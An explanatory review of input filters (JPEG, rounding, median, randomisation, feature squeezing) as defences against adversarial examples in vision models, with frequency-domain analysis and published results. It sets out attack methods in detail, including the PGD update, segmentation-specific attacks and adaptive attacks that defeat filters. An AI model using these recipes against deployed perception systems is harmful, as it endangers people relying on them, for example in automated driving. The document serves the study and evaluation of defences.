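# Input filtering as a system-level defence against adversarial examples in deep vision models

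## What is an adversarial example, and where does a filter stand?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong while a person sees no relevant difference. In the usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, an image-recognition network correctly identifies a panda in one picture but gives a wrong answer for a second picture that looks identical to the eye. An input filter processes every picture before it reaches the network and tries to remove any such change. It is a system-level defence, meaning that engineers add it around a trained model without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training has set).

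Research on the problem began before deep learning. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace it to the spam filters of the mid-2000s, which a sender could evade with small edits to a message. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and showed that deep image classifiers had the same weakness. They wrote the attacked image as x + r, where x is the clean image and r is the perturbation, and searched for the smallest r that would make the network output a chosen label. In one experiment, AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, recognised a set of photographs correctly but labelled the perturbed versions "ostrich".

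The perturbation r differs from ordinary noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits, so strong that a person could hardly read them, a network still classified about half correctly. Adversarial perturbations roughly a sixteenth as large left no digits correctly classified. Perturbations computed for one small network also fooled a second, narrower one on 20.3% of images, while larger random noise fooled the second network on none. So r has structure that several networks respond to, and a filter that works well on camera noise may not remove it.

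### Budgets

Researchers quantify "slightly" with a budget, epsilon, which caps the size of r. They measure that size in one of two ways.

The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single value in the image. An ordinary colour image stores three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A pixel at (120, 64, 200) can end up anywhere between (112, 56, 192) and (128, 72, 208). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write this budget as 8 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, while researchers who rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write it as 8/255 or 0.031.

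The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on it restricts the total change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute that change across the image. In a 32 by 32 colour image, changing every value by 8 gives an L2 norm of about 443, while turning only one black pixel white gives about 442.

Neither norm describes real attackers very well. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* but defend the norms, arguing that a system that fails against such small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. A system that withstands the small changes may still fail against realistic ones.

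### How an attacker finds the perturbation

Most attacks use the network's gradient. For every value in the image, the gradient gives the rate at which the network's error (its loss) would grow if that value rose a little. Training uses gradients to lower the loss by adjusting the weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method does this in one jump, moving every value by the full epsilon in whichever direction raises the loss. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) replaced the jump with many small steps. After each step the attack clips any value that has strayed more than epsilon from the original. Mądry and colleagues made a version of this, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard test. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

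$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)$$

where f is the network, y the correct label, L the loss, α the step size and Π the clipping. Take a single value of 120, with epsilon 8 and steps of 2, and start from the original image for simplicity. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, four steps bring the value to 128. The fifth would make it 130, and the clipping returns it to 128. Had the gradient changed sign on the way, the value would have turned back, and this ability to correct course is what the single jump lacks.

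Some evidence suggests that PGD searches well. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. This depends on the gradient pointing in a useful direction. A defence can degrade the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, an effect known as gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues warn that a failed attack may then show only that the attacker used the wrong method.

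### Attacks on segmentation

Much of the work on filters for driving concerns semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns each pixel a class such as road or pedestrian. Automated vehicles use the resulting map to find road users and interpret the scene, as *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes.

The standard score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels where both the prediction and the truth show that class by the number where either does, then averages the results over the classes. In an image of 100 pixels, for example, 90 might show road and 10 a pedestrian. A network that labels all the road correctly but mistakes 2 of the pedestrian's pixels for road scores 90/92 for road and 8/10 for pedestrian, an mIoU of 0.89. If an attack makes the network label every pixel as road,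 road scores 90/100 and pedestrian scores 0, so the mIoU falls to 0.45. Plain accuracy is a poor guide here because the share of correct pixels falls only from 98% to 90%.

Real mIoU scores are well below 1 even without an attacker. In *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020) used two networks on Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes. On clean images, ICNet reached 67.25% mIoU and FCN reached 48.48%.

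An attack on segmentation has to change the predicted class of thousands of pixels with a single r. The obvious method is to run PGD on the loss averaged over all pixels, but this attack is weak, which once led researchers to believe that segmentation networks were more robust than classifiers. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to how the usual cross-entropy loss weights pixels. If the network gives probability p to a pixel's true class, the gradient with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p. A pixel the attack has already flipped, with p = 0.01, therefore gets a gradient about ten times as large as a pixel that is still correct at p = 0.9, so the attack wastes effort on pixels that are already misclassified. TsallisPGD multiplies each pixel's gradient by p to the power 1 − q, where q is an adjustable setting. At q = 0, the correct pixel gets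 a gradient about nine times as large as the flipped one.

Segmentation models lose their supposed robustness under attacks designed for segmentation. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 of these models, and L-infinity attacks at 8/255 made almost all of them fail so completely that the results no longer separated the better models from the worse. An older filter result that rests on a weak segmentation attack is therefore suspect.

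### The filter and its rivals

An input filter is a function g that takes an image and returns an image. The system computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x). Kapoor and colleagues state two aims for g. It should leave a clean image unchanged, g(x) = x, and restore the original from an attacked image, g(x + r) = x.

Each aim is easy to meet alone. A filter that does nothing leaves clean images unchanged, and a heavy blur removes almost any faint pattern, though it also removes content that f needs, such as a pedestrian. Taken literally, the two aims contradict each other. Two photographs of a still scene, taken a moment apart, may differ by less than 8 levels everywhere. The later one is then a clean image that g must leave alone, but it is also the earlier one plus a permitted r, which g must turn back into the earlier one. A designer can therefore ask only that the filtered image be close to x.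 Closeness doesn't guarantee the real goal, a correct output from f, because even a very small remainder of r can still fool f.

Adversarial training, the main alternative, works on the weights. An attack such as PGD perturbs the training images, and the network learns to classify the perturbed versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem within a problem, in which training picks the weights θ that keep the loss low under the worst perturbation the budget allows:

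$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + r, y)\Big]$$

The training used seven PGD steps per image, so each weight update took about eight gradient computations instead of the usual one. It also lowered clean accuracy, the accuracy on unattacked images, from 95.2% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Robust accuracy, the accuracy on attacked images, was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. These three figures, from 2017, describe the same network at the same perturbation budget, so a robust accuracy is close to meaningless unless the attack is named.

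A detector instead rejects inputs that look suspicious. It also rejects some clean inputs by mistake, and Carlini and colleagues ask anyone proposing a detector to report how much accuracy on clean inputs falls as the rejection threshold tightens. In a moving car, a rejected frame also leaves the vehicle with no map of the road for that instant. A filter always passes an image on. Kapoor and colleagues point out that if the filter barely alters clean images, the system can run it on every input without deciding which ones are adversarial.

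Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort defences by the stage of a model's life at which they act. Adversarial training acts during training, when the defender controls the whole procedure, while filtering and detection act at inference, when the defender controls only the input. Filters appeal to engineers largely because they can go in front of a network without anyone retraining it, even when its training data and code belong to somebody else. A generic step such as JPEG compression can serve several networks at once and takes little computation per image. Kapoor and colleagues give the amount of computation that adversarial training needs on large tasks like segmentation as a reason for looking at filters. Their own filter is less portable than JPEG, since they fit it to perturbations computed on a particular network.

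### What the attacker knows

How well a filter appears to work depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A filter-unaware attacker has a copy of the network f, runs PGD on it and submits the result, not knowing that the system applies the filter g first. Papers on filters often call this setting grey-box, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term for any partial knowledge, such as knowing a network's architecture without its weights.

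An adaptive attacker knows about the filter and targets the filter and the network together. NIST classifies this as a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system.

Other attackers can only query the system. They submit images and use the returned labels or confidence scores to decide how to change the images. According to NIST, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Because every output comes from f(g(x)), the filter shapes their attack even if they don't know it exists. In this respect they are better placed than the filter-unaware attacker, who has the network's weights but computes the attack on f alone.

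Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and call a defence's success against one "an absolute bare-minimum". They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system must stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A case cited by NIST suggests that real attackers are seldom that thorough. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. But such edits are not limited to a budget of 8/255, and a filter designed to remove faint perturbations is not particularly suited to countering them.

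### The filtered system is a classifier too

The filter g and the classifier f together form one function, f(g(x)), that takes an image and returns a label. This function can have its own adversarial examples, which may differ from the ones that fool f alone.

In a toy example with two pixels, a network computes the score 3a − b − 190 from pixel values a and b, and answers "pedestrian" when the score is positive. A clean image with both values at 100 scores 10. An attacker who knows only the network and can change each value by up to 8 lowers a to 92 and raises b to 108, which reduces the score to −22. A filter that replaces both values with their average leaves the clean image unchanged and restores the attacked image to 100 and 100, so it meets both aims exactly. But an attacker who knows about the averaging can lower both values to 92 instead. The filter doesn't change that image, and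 the score is −6.

The filter did cut the largest possible drop in the score from 32 to 16. If the clean score had been 20, the filtered system would have withstood every attack within the budget, while the bare network would still have failed. Measuring how much protection of this kind a real filter gives requires attacking f(g(x)) as a whole.

If g is smooth, an attacker can run PGD on the combined function just as on f, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that this often defeats the defence. For filters that block or scramble the gradient by rounding, compressing or randomising, they used BPDA, which substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and EOT, which averages gradients over many random draws.

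## How do fixed image filters work?

A fixed filter applies a predefined rule to every image, such as rounding the pixel values or averaging neighbouring pixels. It needs no training, unlike the generative models that some later defences use to rebuild images. The rule discards some of the information in the image, and its designer hopes that this includes most of the perturbation and little that the network needs.

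### Averaging and rounding

One simple filter replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its left and right neighbours. If a perturbation adds +8, −8 and +8 to three neighbouring pixels, the filter changes the middle value from −8 to about +2.7, so the alternating pattern loses two thirds of its strength. If the perturbation adds +8 to all three, the average also rises by 8 and the filter removes nothing. Averaging over more pixels weakens fine patterns further, but it also blurs the picture and still does not reduce the constant shift.

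Rounding pixel values removes a small perturbation at some pixels and enlarges it at others. Suppose a filter rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 32. A pixel of 100 becomes 96, and a shift of +8 makes no difference, because 108 also rounds to 96. But if the pixel starts at 108, the same shift moves it to 116, which rounds to 128, so the output changes by 32. Out of every 32 consecutive values, 8 are close enough to a boundary for this to happen. The shift therefore disappears at about three-quarters of pixels and grows to 32 at the rest. The average shift is still 8, so a network that adds up many pixels may receive about the same total change as before. The root-mean-square change doubles, from 8 to 16.

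Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a smaller set of evenly spaced levels. To keep i bits, *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) scales each value to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 2^i − 1, rounds the result to a whole number and divides by 2^i − 1. Keeping four bits leaves 16 levels per colour channel, 17 apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Rounding pixel values to fewer bits works best when the values lie far from the rounding boundaries. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so one bit per pixel is enough to read them. A perturbation of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale then can't push a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8 across the cutoff at 0.5. Pixel values in photographs span the whole range, and many lie near a boundary.

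### JPEG compression

JPEG also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of patterns instead of single pixels. *Shield* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) describes how the encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, then stores the colour channels at a lower resolution because human eyes see little fine colour detail. The lower resolution largely averages out a perturbation that alternates in colour from pixel to pixel.

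The encoder next cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. The DCT describes a block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a flat one through broad waves to a near-checkerboard. The 64 weights, called coefficients, contain the same information as the 64 pixels.

Quantisation causes the main loss. The encoder divides each coefficient c by a step size q from a table and rounds the result, and the decoder multiplies by q again:

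$$c' = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

JPEG rounds the coefficients of a frequency transform in steps. These steps are generally larger for fine patterns, which people notice less, and a lower quality setting enlarges all of them. The decoder then inverts the transform, enlarges the colour channels and converts the image back to red, green and blue.

At JPEG quality 50, the standard brightness table has a step of 16 for the flat pattern and 99 for the finest one. A perturbation that brightens a whole block by 8 adds 64 to the flat coefficient, which is exactly four steps, so rounding preserves all of it. A checkerboard of +4 and −4 on an otherwise smooth block adds about 26 to the finest coefficient, roughly a quarter of a step, and rounding removes it. But at quality 75 the steps are half as large, so 26 is slightly more than half a step. It rounds up to 50, which makes the checkerboard almost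 twice as strong.

Das and colleagues expect JPEG to help because attacks aren't designed to preserve an image's normal mix of patterns and tend to add fine ones. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) likewise attributes most of the gain to suppressing fine patterns. It found that the newer JPEG2000 protected better than JPEG, especially at high compression.

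*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) gives a geometric argument. Image collections consist mostly of JPEG files, so networks learn from images that JPEG can produce. A perturbation probably moves an image out of that set, and compressing the image again moves it back into the set, though it does not necessarily restore the original image.

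The filter also has to run after the attacker's last chance to alter the image. Compressing an image before the attacker perturbs it can make the network easier to fool, according to *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026).

### Medians and similar patches

A median filter slides a small window over the image and replaces the central pixel with the median of the values in the window. If one pixel in a grey area has turned white, the filter makes it grey again. The filter therefore works well against attacks that change a few pixels a lot, and it keeps the edges of large objects sharp. But it also deletes details that fill less than half the window, such as a thin wire.

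A median filter can fail completely against a faint pattern spread over the whole image. In a checkerboard of +8 and −8 on a flat background, five of the nine pixels in any 3 by 3 window share the central pixel's value, so the filter leaves the pattern unchanged.

For each small patch of an image, non-local means searches a larger surrounding area for similar patches and averages them. In one setting, Xu and colleagues compared patches of 3 by 3 pixels within an area of 11 by 11. Averaging cancels random noise, which differs from patch to patch, but keeps recurring structure, such as the edge of a roof. The method assumes that the noise averages to zero. An adversarial perturbation may not, and if it shifts similar patches in the same direction, averaging preserves it.

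### Rebuilding from pixels or patches

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried two filters that rebuild the image. Total variation minimisation drops about half the pixels at random and looks for the simplest image z that fits the rest:

$$\min_z \; \|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

Here x is the incoming image, M is 1 at the kept pixels and 0 elsewhere, and TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. λ sets how much low total variation counts relative to a close match with the kept pixels.

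A row with values 100, 108, 92, 108, 100 has a total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, of 8 + 16 + 16 + 8 = 48. Setting every value to 100 reduces it to zero. A single edge from 100 to 200 has a total variation of 100 whether it is sharp or gradual, so blurring the edge would not lower the total. The filter therefore erases ripples and fine texture, but a constant shift over a large area adds to the total variation only at the area's border and mostly survives. The filter has to repeat the minimisation for every image, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that this slows the system down.

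Image quilting rebuilds the incoming image from patches of other images, so none of the attacker's pixels reach the network. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from clean training photographs. For each part of the incoming image, the filter finds the most similar patch in the collection, or picks at random among the ten most similar. It then stitches the chosen patches together along seams that hide the joins. The perturbation can still influence which patches the filter chooses, and the result is a crude copy even when the incoming image is clean.

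### Random resizing and padding

Some filters leave the perturbation almost intact but move it. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) enlarges a 299 × 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fills the border with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

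The filter relies on the perturbation being tuned to exact pixel positions. A pattern that fools the network at one size and position may have no effect once it is resized slightly or shifted by a few pixels. The resizing blends neighbouring pixels slightly but loses little information, so accuracy on clean images stayed high. On 5,000 clean images that all the tested networks had classified correctly without the filter, accuracy with it ranged from 97.3% to 99.3%, depending on the network.

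### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues advised against using a single filter as a defence in its own right. Their method, feature squeezing, uses filters to detect attacks. The network classifies the image twice, before and after filtering, and the system compares the two sets of class probabilities:

$$s(x) = \|f(x) - f(g(x))\|_1$$

The score s is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities for the raw and filtered images. It runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 2. If the network gives "pedestrian" 0.9 and "road" 0.1 for the raw image but 0.2 and 0.8 for the filtered one, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. With several filters, the system takes the highest score and rejects the image if that score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images used for calibration would be rejected. Setting it this way requires no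 adversarial examples.

Combining filters helps because rounding removes small changes to many pixels, while a median filter removes large changes to a few. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best combination used 5-bit rounding, a 2 by 2 median filter and non-local means. It detected 86% of successful adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 8.3% of clean images. But it detected only 43% of the examples made with the single-step fast gradient sign method, and a similar combination detected 21% of such examples on CIFAR-10.

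Detecting an adversarial image with a filter is easier than repairing it, because the filter only has to change the model's prediction, not correct it. But if the perturbation still works after filtering, the model gives the same wrong label to the filtered and unfiltered images, so the detection score is low. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes an attack that searches for such images.

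### Early tests against filter-unaware attacks

Adaptive attacks later broke many of these filters, as Qiu, Zeng and colleagues recount in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020). The early results are still useful because they show how filters affect perturbations not designed to survive them.

Dziugaite and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 75 against fast gradient sign method attacks on OverFeat, an early ImageNet classifier. A perturbation of 1/255 cut accuracy from 58% on clean images to 23%, and compression brought it back to 48%. Compression helped less against larger perturbations, raising accuracy from 11% to 26% at 5/255 and from 9% to 17% at 10/255.

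As a control, they also took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back. This noise was exactly as strong as JPEG's changes, but at the smallest budget it lowered accuracy to 7%, whereas JPEG raised it to 48%. So JPEG did not help merely by disturbing the image.

Guo and colleagues compared five filters on ResNet-50, which classified 76% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. They used four attacks, including DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both search for a very small perturbation that changes the label. Under these attacks, averaging the predictions for 30 enlarged random crops gave 40 to 60% accuracy, while total variation minimisation and quilting gave 30 to 40%. Quilting lost hardly any accuracy as the attacks grew stronger, but it severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

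Much of that damage occurred because the network had not been trained on filtered images. When Guo and colleagues retrained it on quilted images, the system withstood 80 to 90% of the original attacks, which had been computed on the old network. When they computed new attacks on the retrained networks, still without including the filter, accuracy fell to 31–40% for quilting and 31–48% for total variation minimisation, while JPEG and bit-depth reduction were weak defences. Retraining also removes the convenience of leaving the network unchanged.

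Xu and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified images from each of several collections. For ImageNet, they ran nine attacks against MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Filter | Clean images | Single-step attack | Iterative sign attack | Carlini–Wagner L2 (one target) | Mean of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2.8 |
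| 4-bit rounding | 68.0 | 5 | 4 | 84 | 52.1 |
| Median, 2 by 2 | 65.4 | 22 | 28 | 81 | 68.1 |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 62.1 | 33 | 41 | 77 | 67.2 |
| Non-local means | 65.4 | 10 | 25 | 87 | 57.1 |

The averages look respectable mainly because the filters did well against attacks that keep the perturbation as small as possible. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations in that column had an average L2 norm of 0.67, compared with 3.0 for the single-step attack. Xu and colleagues suspected that their filters worked only against the smaller perturbations.

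An experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests that the success of fixed filters may have little to do with removing the adversarial perturbation. They computed attacks on images of 330 by 330 pixels, then enlarged the images by one pixel in each dimension. Accuracy on the Inception-v3 classifier rose from 2.6% to 99.4% under DeepFool and from 2.6% to 97.8% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The enlargement removes almost nothing, but these attacks stop as soon as the image is just past the network's decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can move it back. Against the single-step attack with a perturbation limit of 10/255, the same enlargement raised accuracy only from 36.4% to 51.0%.

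This affects how to interpret other high scores from the period. Das and colleagues reported that JPEG undid up to 98% of the damage from DeepFool, about the same as a one-pixel enlargement achieved in the other experiment. Results against single-step attacks are a better test of whether a filter removes a perturbation, and they are much weaker.

### Tests from 2026

Researchers still use the same filters as a quick check on new attacks. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that read a computer screen and decide where to click. JPEG compression at quality 75 and a light blur each cut the success rate of its untargeted attack from 75% to below 21% on one model and from 73% to below 17% on another. On clean screens, JPEG compression lowered the first model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points and the second's by less than 1.

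Fixed filters offer less protection at gentler settings. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) found that JPEG compression at quality 90 and 6-bit rounding had little effect against attacks on segmentation and object detection. The benefit also depends on the task. In the simulated control tasks of *ARB4WM* (2026), JPEG and median filtering recovered part of the lost performance. They helped in one task because its scene contains redundant visual cues that stay recognisable after filtering, but they could also blur the thin pole that the system must balance in another.

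In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (September 2026), Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues tested whether the network's architecture matters. They compared ResNet50 with MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, two smaller networks common in cameras and other devices. The smaller networks save computation by filtering each channel separately before mixing the channels, a design called depthwise-separable convolution. The researchers used the fast gradient sign method to attack 500 Tiny ImageNet images that all three networks had classified correctly, and tested six filters that the attacker did not know about.

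At the smallest budget, the attack fooled ResNet50 on 471 images, MobileNetV2 on 454 and EfficientNetB0 on all 500. The middle columns below show the percentage of these images that each filter restored to the correct label. The last column gives EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean images after filtering. Without a filter, it would be 100%.

| Filter | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 | EfficientNetB0, clean |
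|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | 52.2 | 16.3 | 0.2 | 57.0 |
| Blur, then JPEG 75 | 31.2 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 |
| Strong Gaussian blur | 29.1 | 17.6 | 0.4 | 63.2 |
| Median, 5 by 5 | 22.1 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 55.2 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 0.6 | 80.4 |
| Shrink to half size, enlarge | 15.7 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 73.4 |

The filters were fast. Rounding took 0.02 milliseconds per image and JPEG took 0.74, while the networks themselves took 390 or more on an ordinary processor. But the recovery figures are poor, even though they come from a tiny perturbation. The study used a budget of 0.001 on pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, which is about a sixtieth of the usual 8/255 after adjusting for scale. At every larger budget, recovery on MobileNetV2 stayed below 9%.

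Mukta and colleagues attribute this to architecture. They suggest that gradients in depthwise-separable networks line up more closely with the perturbation, while the shortcut connections in ResNet50 carry coarse, undamaged information past the disturbed details. They did not test this explanation, and three networks are a small sample to generalise from. Xu and colleagues had already tried such filters on a depthwise-separable network, MobileNet, although Mukta and colleagues state that nobody had. On that network, a 2 by 2 median filter brought accuracy to 68% on average over nine attacks and to 22% against the single-step attack. The type of attack may therefore explain much of the apparent effect of architecture.

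The near-zero results for EfficientNetB0 need particular caution. The study reports an image quality of 4.56 decibels for the attacked images at every budget. On the usual definition, this is a typical error of about 150 levels out of 255, far more than any of the budgets allows. Mukta and colleagues attribute the figure to the network's internal scaling and exclude it from their comparison of image quality, but keep the recovery results. If the attacked images reached the network on the wrong scale, every filter would fail at every budget, which is what the study found.

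Mukta and colleagues also argue that a defence that fails against the single-step attack, the weakest they know of, will fail against all stronger ones. The earlier experiments suggest otherwise when the attacker is unaware of the filter. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack are stronger than the single-step attack against an unfiltered network, but filters undo them far more easily.

They advise using filters to detect attacked images on these networks, because filtering changes many predictions on clean images and hardly any on attacked ones. Feature squeezing relies on the opposite pattern, since it rejects an image when filtering changes the prediction. On a network that behaved as they describe, it would reject many clean images and let nearly all attacked ones through.

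## Which frequencies do adversarial perturbations occupy?

Blurring and JPEG compression mostly remove fine patterns, so they protect a network only if adversarial perturbations consist mostly of fine patterns. Many defences were built on this assumption. Measurements support it for some networks and contradict it for others, and an attacker can deliberately violate it.

### Images as sums of waves

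The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) describes an image as a sum of waves, from very broad ones to ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. For an image x of M by N pixels, it gives one coefficient for each pair of frequencies u and v:

$$X(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)}$$

The frequencies count how many full waves fit down and across the image. Each coefficient is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave and whose angle gives the position of its crests. The magnitudes of all the coefficients form the spectrum. An inverse transform adds up the waves and returns the original image exactly. The DCT, which JPEG uses, is closely related but uses only cosines, and some studies of perturbations use it instead of the DFT.

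Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, such as the division between road and sky. High frequencies carry fine texture and the sharpness of edges. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies.

In a single row of eight pixels, a perturbation that adds 8 to every pixel has one non-zero Fourier coefficient, 64, at frequency 0. A perturbation that alternates between +8 and −8 also has one non-zero coefficient of 64, but at frequency 4, the highest that eight pixels can represent. Both have the same L-infinity and L2 norms, so a budget set in either norm allows both equally.

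A frequency filter multiplies each coefficient by a chosen number and transforms the result back into an image. A low-pass filter multiplies by 1 below some cutoff and by 0 above it, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. Blurring is a gentler low-pass filter. For example, the three-pixel average multiplies frequency k of the eight-pixel row (with its ends joined) by (1 + 2cos(2πk/8))/3. This factor is 1 at frequency 0, 0.80 at frequency 1 and −1/3 at frequency 4.

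A linear, shift-invariant filter g acts on the image x and the perturbation r separately, so g(x + r) = g(x) + g(r). At each frequency, it keeps the same fraction of each. A low-pass filter therefore works only if the harmful part of the perturbation lies above the cutoff and the content the network needs lies below it.

### The evidence for high frequencies

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, ran four attacks, including PGD and the fast gradient sign method, on 200 CIFAR-10 images. They compared each DCT coefficient before and after the attack and found the largest relative changes at middle and high frequencies. But a relative measure exaggerates high frequencies, because photographs have little strength there. For example, adding 1 to every coefficient changes a coefficient of 100 by 1% and a coefficient of 2 by 50%.

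Wang and colleagues also argued mathematically that attackers who want small distortions should prefer high frequencies, because the sum of the absolute pixel changes is at least as large as the change in the zero-frequency coefficient. The inequality is correct, but it also holds for every other frequency, so it gives an attacker no reason to prefer one over another.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) had already measured absolute strength in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They ran PGD on every test image, subtracted the clean image from the attacked one, took the DFT of the difference, and averaged the spectra over the images that the network misclassified. For a network trained without adversarial examples, the perturbations were about equally strong at all frequencies. These perturbations resemble high-frequency noise only by comparison with photographs.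 For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations lay mostly at low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

Yin and colleagues found the same contrast when they added single waves of fixed strength to CIFAR-10 images, without optimising the waves to fool the network. The naturally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained one made far fewer errors at high frequencies but more at the lowest. Under random noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, the naturally trained network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one.

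These results explain why removing high frequencies does not make a network robust. The filter blocks the high-frequency part of the perturbation, but the network is also vulnerable at most of the frequencies that remain. Yin and colleagues expected an attacker who searches only those frequencies to find errors easily, so they predicted that JPEG compression would fail against worst-case perturbations.

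Removing high frequencies also discards information that networks can use. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs, for which guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy. Accuracy was above 30% on low-pass filtered pictures, which looked like blobs of colour, and above 50% on high-pass filtered pictures, in which people could see almost nothing until the researchers rescaled the pixel values.

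A low-pass filter can also reduce accuracy on foggy or low-contrast images. Fog and low contrast change an image mainly at low frequencies, and a network that receives only low frequencies depends on them more. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a low-pass filter in front of it. Its accuracy was 82% on foggy images and 69% on low-contrast images, compared with 90% and 82% for an unfiltered network. On blurred images, the filter raised accuracy from 73% to 89%.

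### Dataset, training and architecture

Much of the evidence that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency came from CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet and TinyImageNet. They took the gradient of the network's output with respect to the perturbation, then computed the gradient's DCT to find the frequencies to which the output is most sensitive.

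Adversarial perturbations against naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks were mostly high-frequency, and adversarial training moved them to lower frequencies. For ImageNet and TinyImageNet networks, the perturbations were in low to middle frequencies even before adversarial training. The pattern held for a second architecture and for shrunken ImageNet images, so Maiya and colleagues attribute it to the content of the datasets.

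They also trained networks on images with part of the spectrum missing. Dropping 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Dropping most of the highest quarter made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10. This limits what low-pass filters can do. On ImageNet, a filter can remove the highest frequencies with little or no loss of accuracy, but much of the perturbation is at lower frequencies. On CIFAR-10, more of the perturbation is at high frequencies, but so is more of the information that the network needs.

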